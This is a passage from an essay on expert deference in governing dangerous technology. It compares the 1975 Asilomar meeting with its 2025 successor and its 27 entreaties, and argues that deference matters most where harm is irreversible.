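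Experts on dangerous technology have a mixed record. The biologists of 1974 feared hazards that turned out to be almost non-existent, and the specialists who forecast the recent laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI. Both groups were too pessimistic, which is the safer mistake when the harm would be irreversible. But experts can also overlook problems outside their field, as the scientists at Asilomar did with farming. Their knowledge gives an amateur good reason to believe them about how likely a virus is to escape, but much less reason to accept their view of how much risk other people should bear for the research.

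The organisers of a meeting in February 2025, fifty years after Asilomar, tried to include many more of those other people. They brought about 300 participants from 25 countries to the same conference centre, including artists, activists, social scientists and members of indigenous groups. About a fifth were younger researchers. Clark reports that Luis Campos, the historian who led the organisers, described three competing memories of 1975 in his opening address. Some people remember a model of responsible self-government, some a needless disruption of good research, and some an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

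The participants discussed five broad themes, including biological weapons, AI and synthetic cells. They soon found they could not agree on even one position paper for each theme. Instead, they published 27 "entreaties", which Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes as calls for dialogue and recommendations. Each needed the support of only 10% of those attending, about 30 people. In two entreaties on using biotechnology in conservation, participants set out the arguments on both sides and said they hoped people would overcome their differences.

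The blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* contrasts these entreaties with the single statement of 1975. The scientists in 1975 promised to restrict their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. People who sign the entreaties are mostly asking others to act. They commit themselves to nothing, so a regulator has no promise to enforce.

An AI user who wanted to defer to the 2025 meeting would therefore have trouble finding out what its participants recommended. Up to 90% of them might have declined to support any given entreaty. This was partly because the membership was wider than in 1975, and partly because the organisers opened the discussion to almost everything, whereas those of 1975 had chosen one narrow question. Broad groups may still be able to agree on something specific. The 38 scientists who warned against mirror bacteria did so two months before the meeting, although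 they were a much narrower group.

The 300 carefully chosen participants did not represent the public either. *On Trust* (Kong, 2025), one of the entreaties, calls them "our own collective bubble". Cobb notes that they barely discussed several of the most disputed subjects, including experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had wanted them to. A meeting that represents more people than Asilomar did will probably reach fewer clear decisions, but a norm for millions of strangers needs both wide acceptance and a clear instruction.

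### Which acts deserve deference

The objections are stronger for some acts than for others, mainly because some mistakes are easier to correct. As an invented example, suppose that a new technique has a 98% chance of bringing one unit of benefit a year for 50 years, and a 2% chance of causing a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. Going ahead now is worth 29 units on average. If a year's pause would show whether the technique is safe, waiting is worth about 48, because it gives up one year of benefit but avoids the disaster.

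If people could repair the damage for 5 units, going ahead at once would be worth about 49 units, slightly more than waiting. And if nobody learned anything during the year, the pause would only postpone the same gamble. Deference therefore makes most sense when one act could do irreversible harm and somebody is using the delay to learn more.

All four objections are weakest for acts of this kind, such as releasing a self-spreading organism. Past mavericks rarely had the power to do anything comparable. A person who releases such an organism imposes her judgement on everyone affected without asking them, so complaints about power and legitimacy count against her as well. Trial and error is a poor way to learn when the first error may leave no chance to try again. Even a somewhat unrepresentative group of experts deserves deference here if it publishes its reasons and agrees to review its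 decision.

The objections are strong for additive and repairable harms. If a few people try a different way of reporting software flaws, others can compare the results and change the rules within months. The objections are strongest for dissent, publishing evidence, and exposing wrongdoing, because these are the main ways a community discovers that its experts are wrong or that its leaders have deceived it. A commenter on Hornbein's post suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which is a better slogan for such cases than the original. But people must also be free to say what they think, since private disagreement would not have helped the dissenters in Weatherall and O'Connor's model or the public in Ellsberg's time.

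Publishing a dangerous method is the hardest case, because it both contributes to debate and cannot be undone. People can often contribute to the debate without releasing the method. The kernel team now lets people announce a flaw they have found while keeping the code that triggers it private, and a biologist can criticise a moratorium without publishing the method it was meant to restrict.

The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses known to infect people out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, according to Rice University, a user had put the data back and shared the altered model online. That user may have had good reasons to think the developers were too cautious, but could have published those reasons without releasing the altered model.
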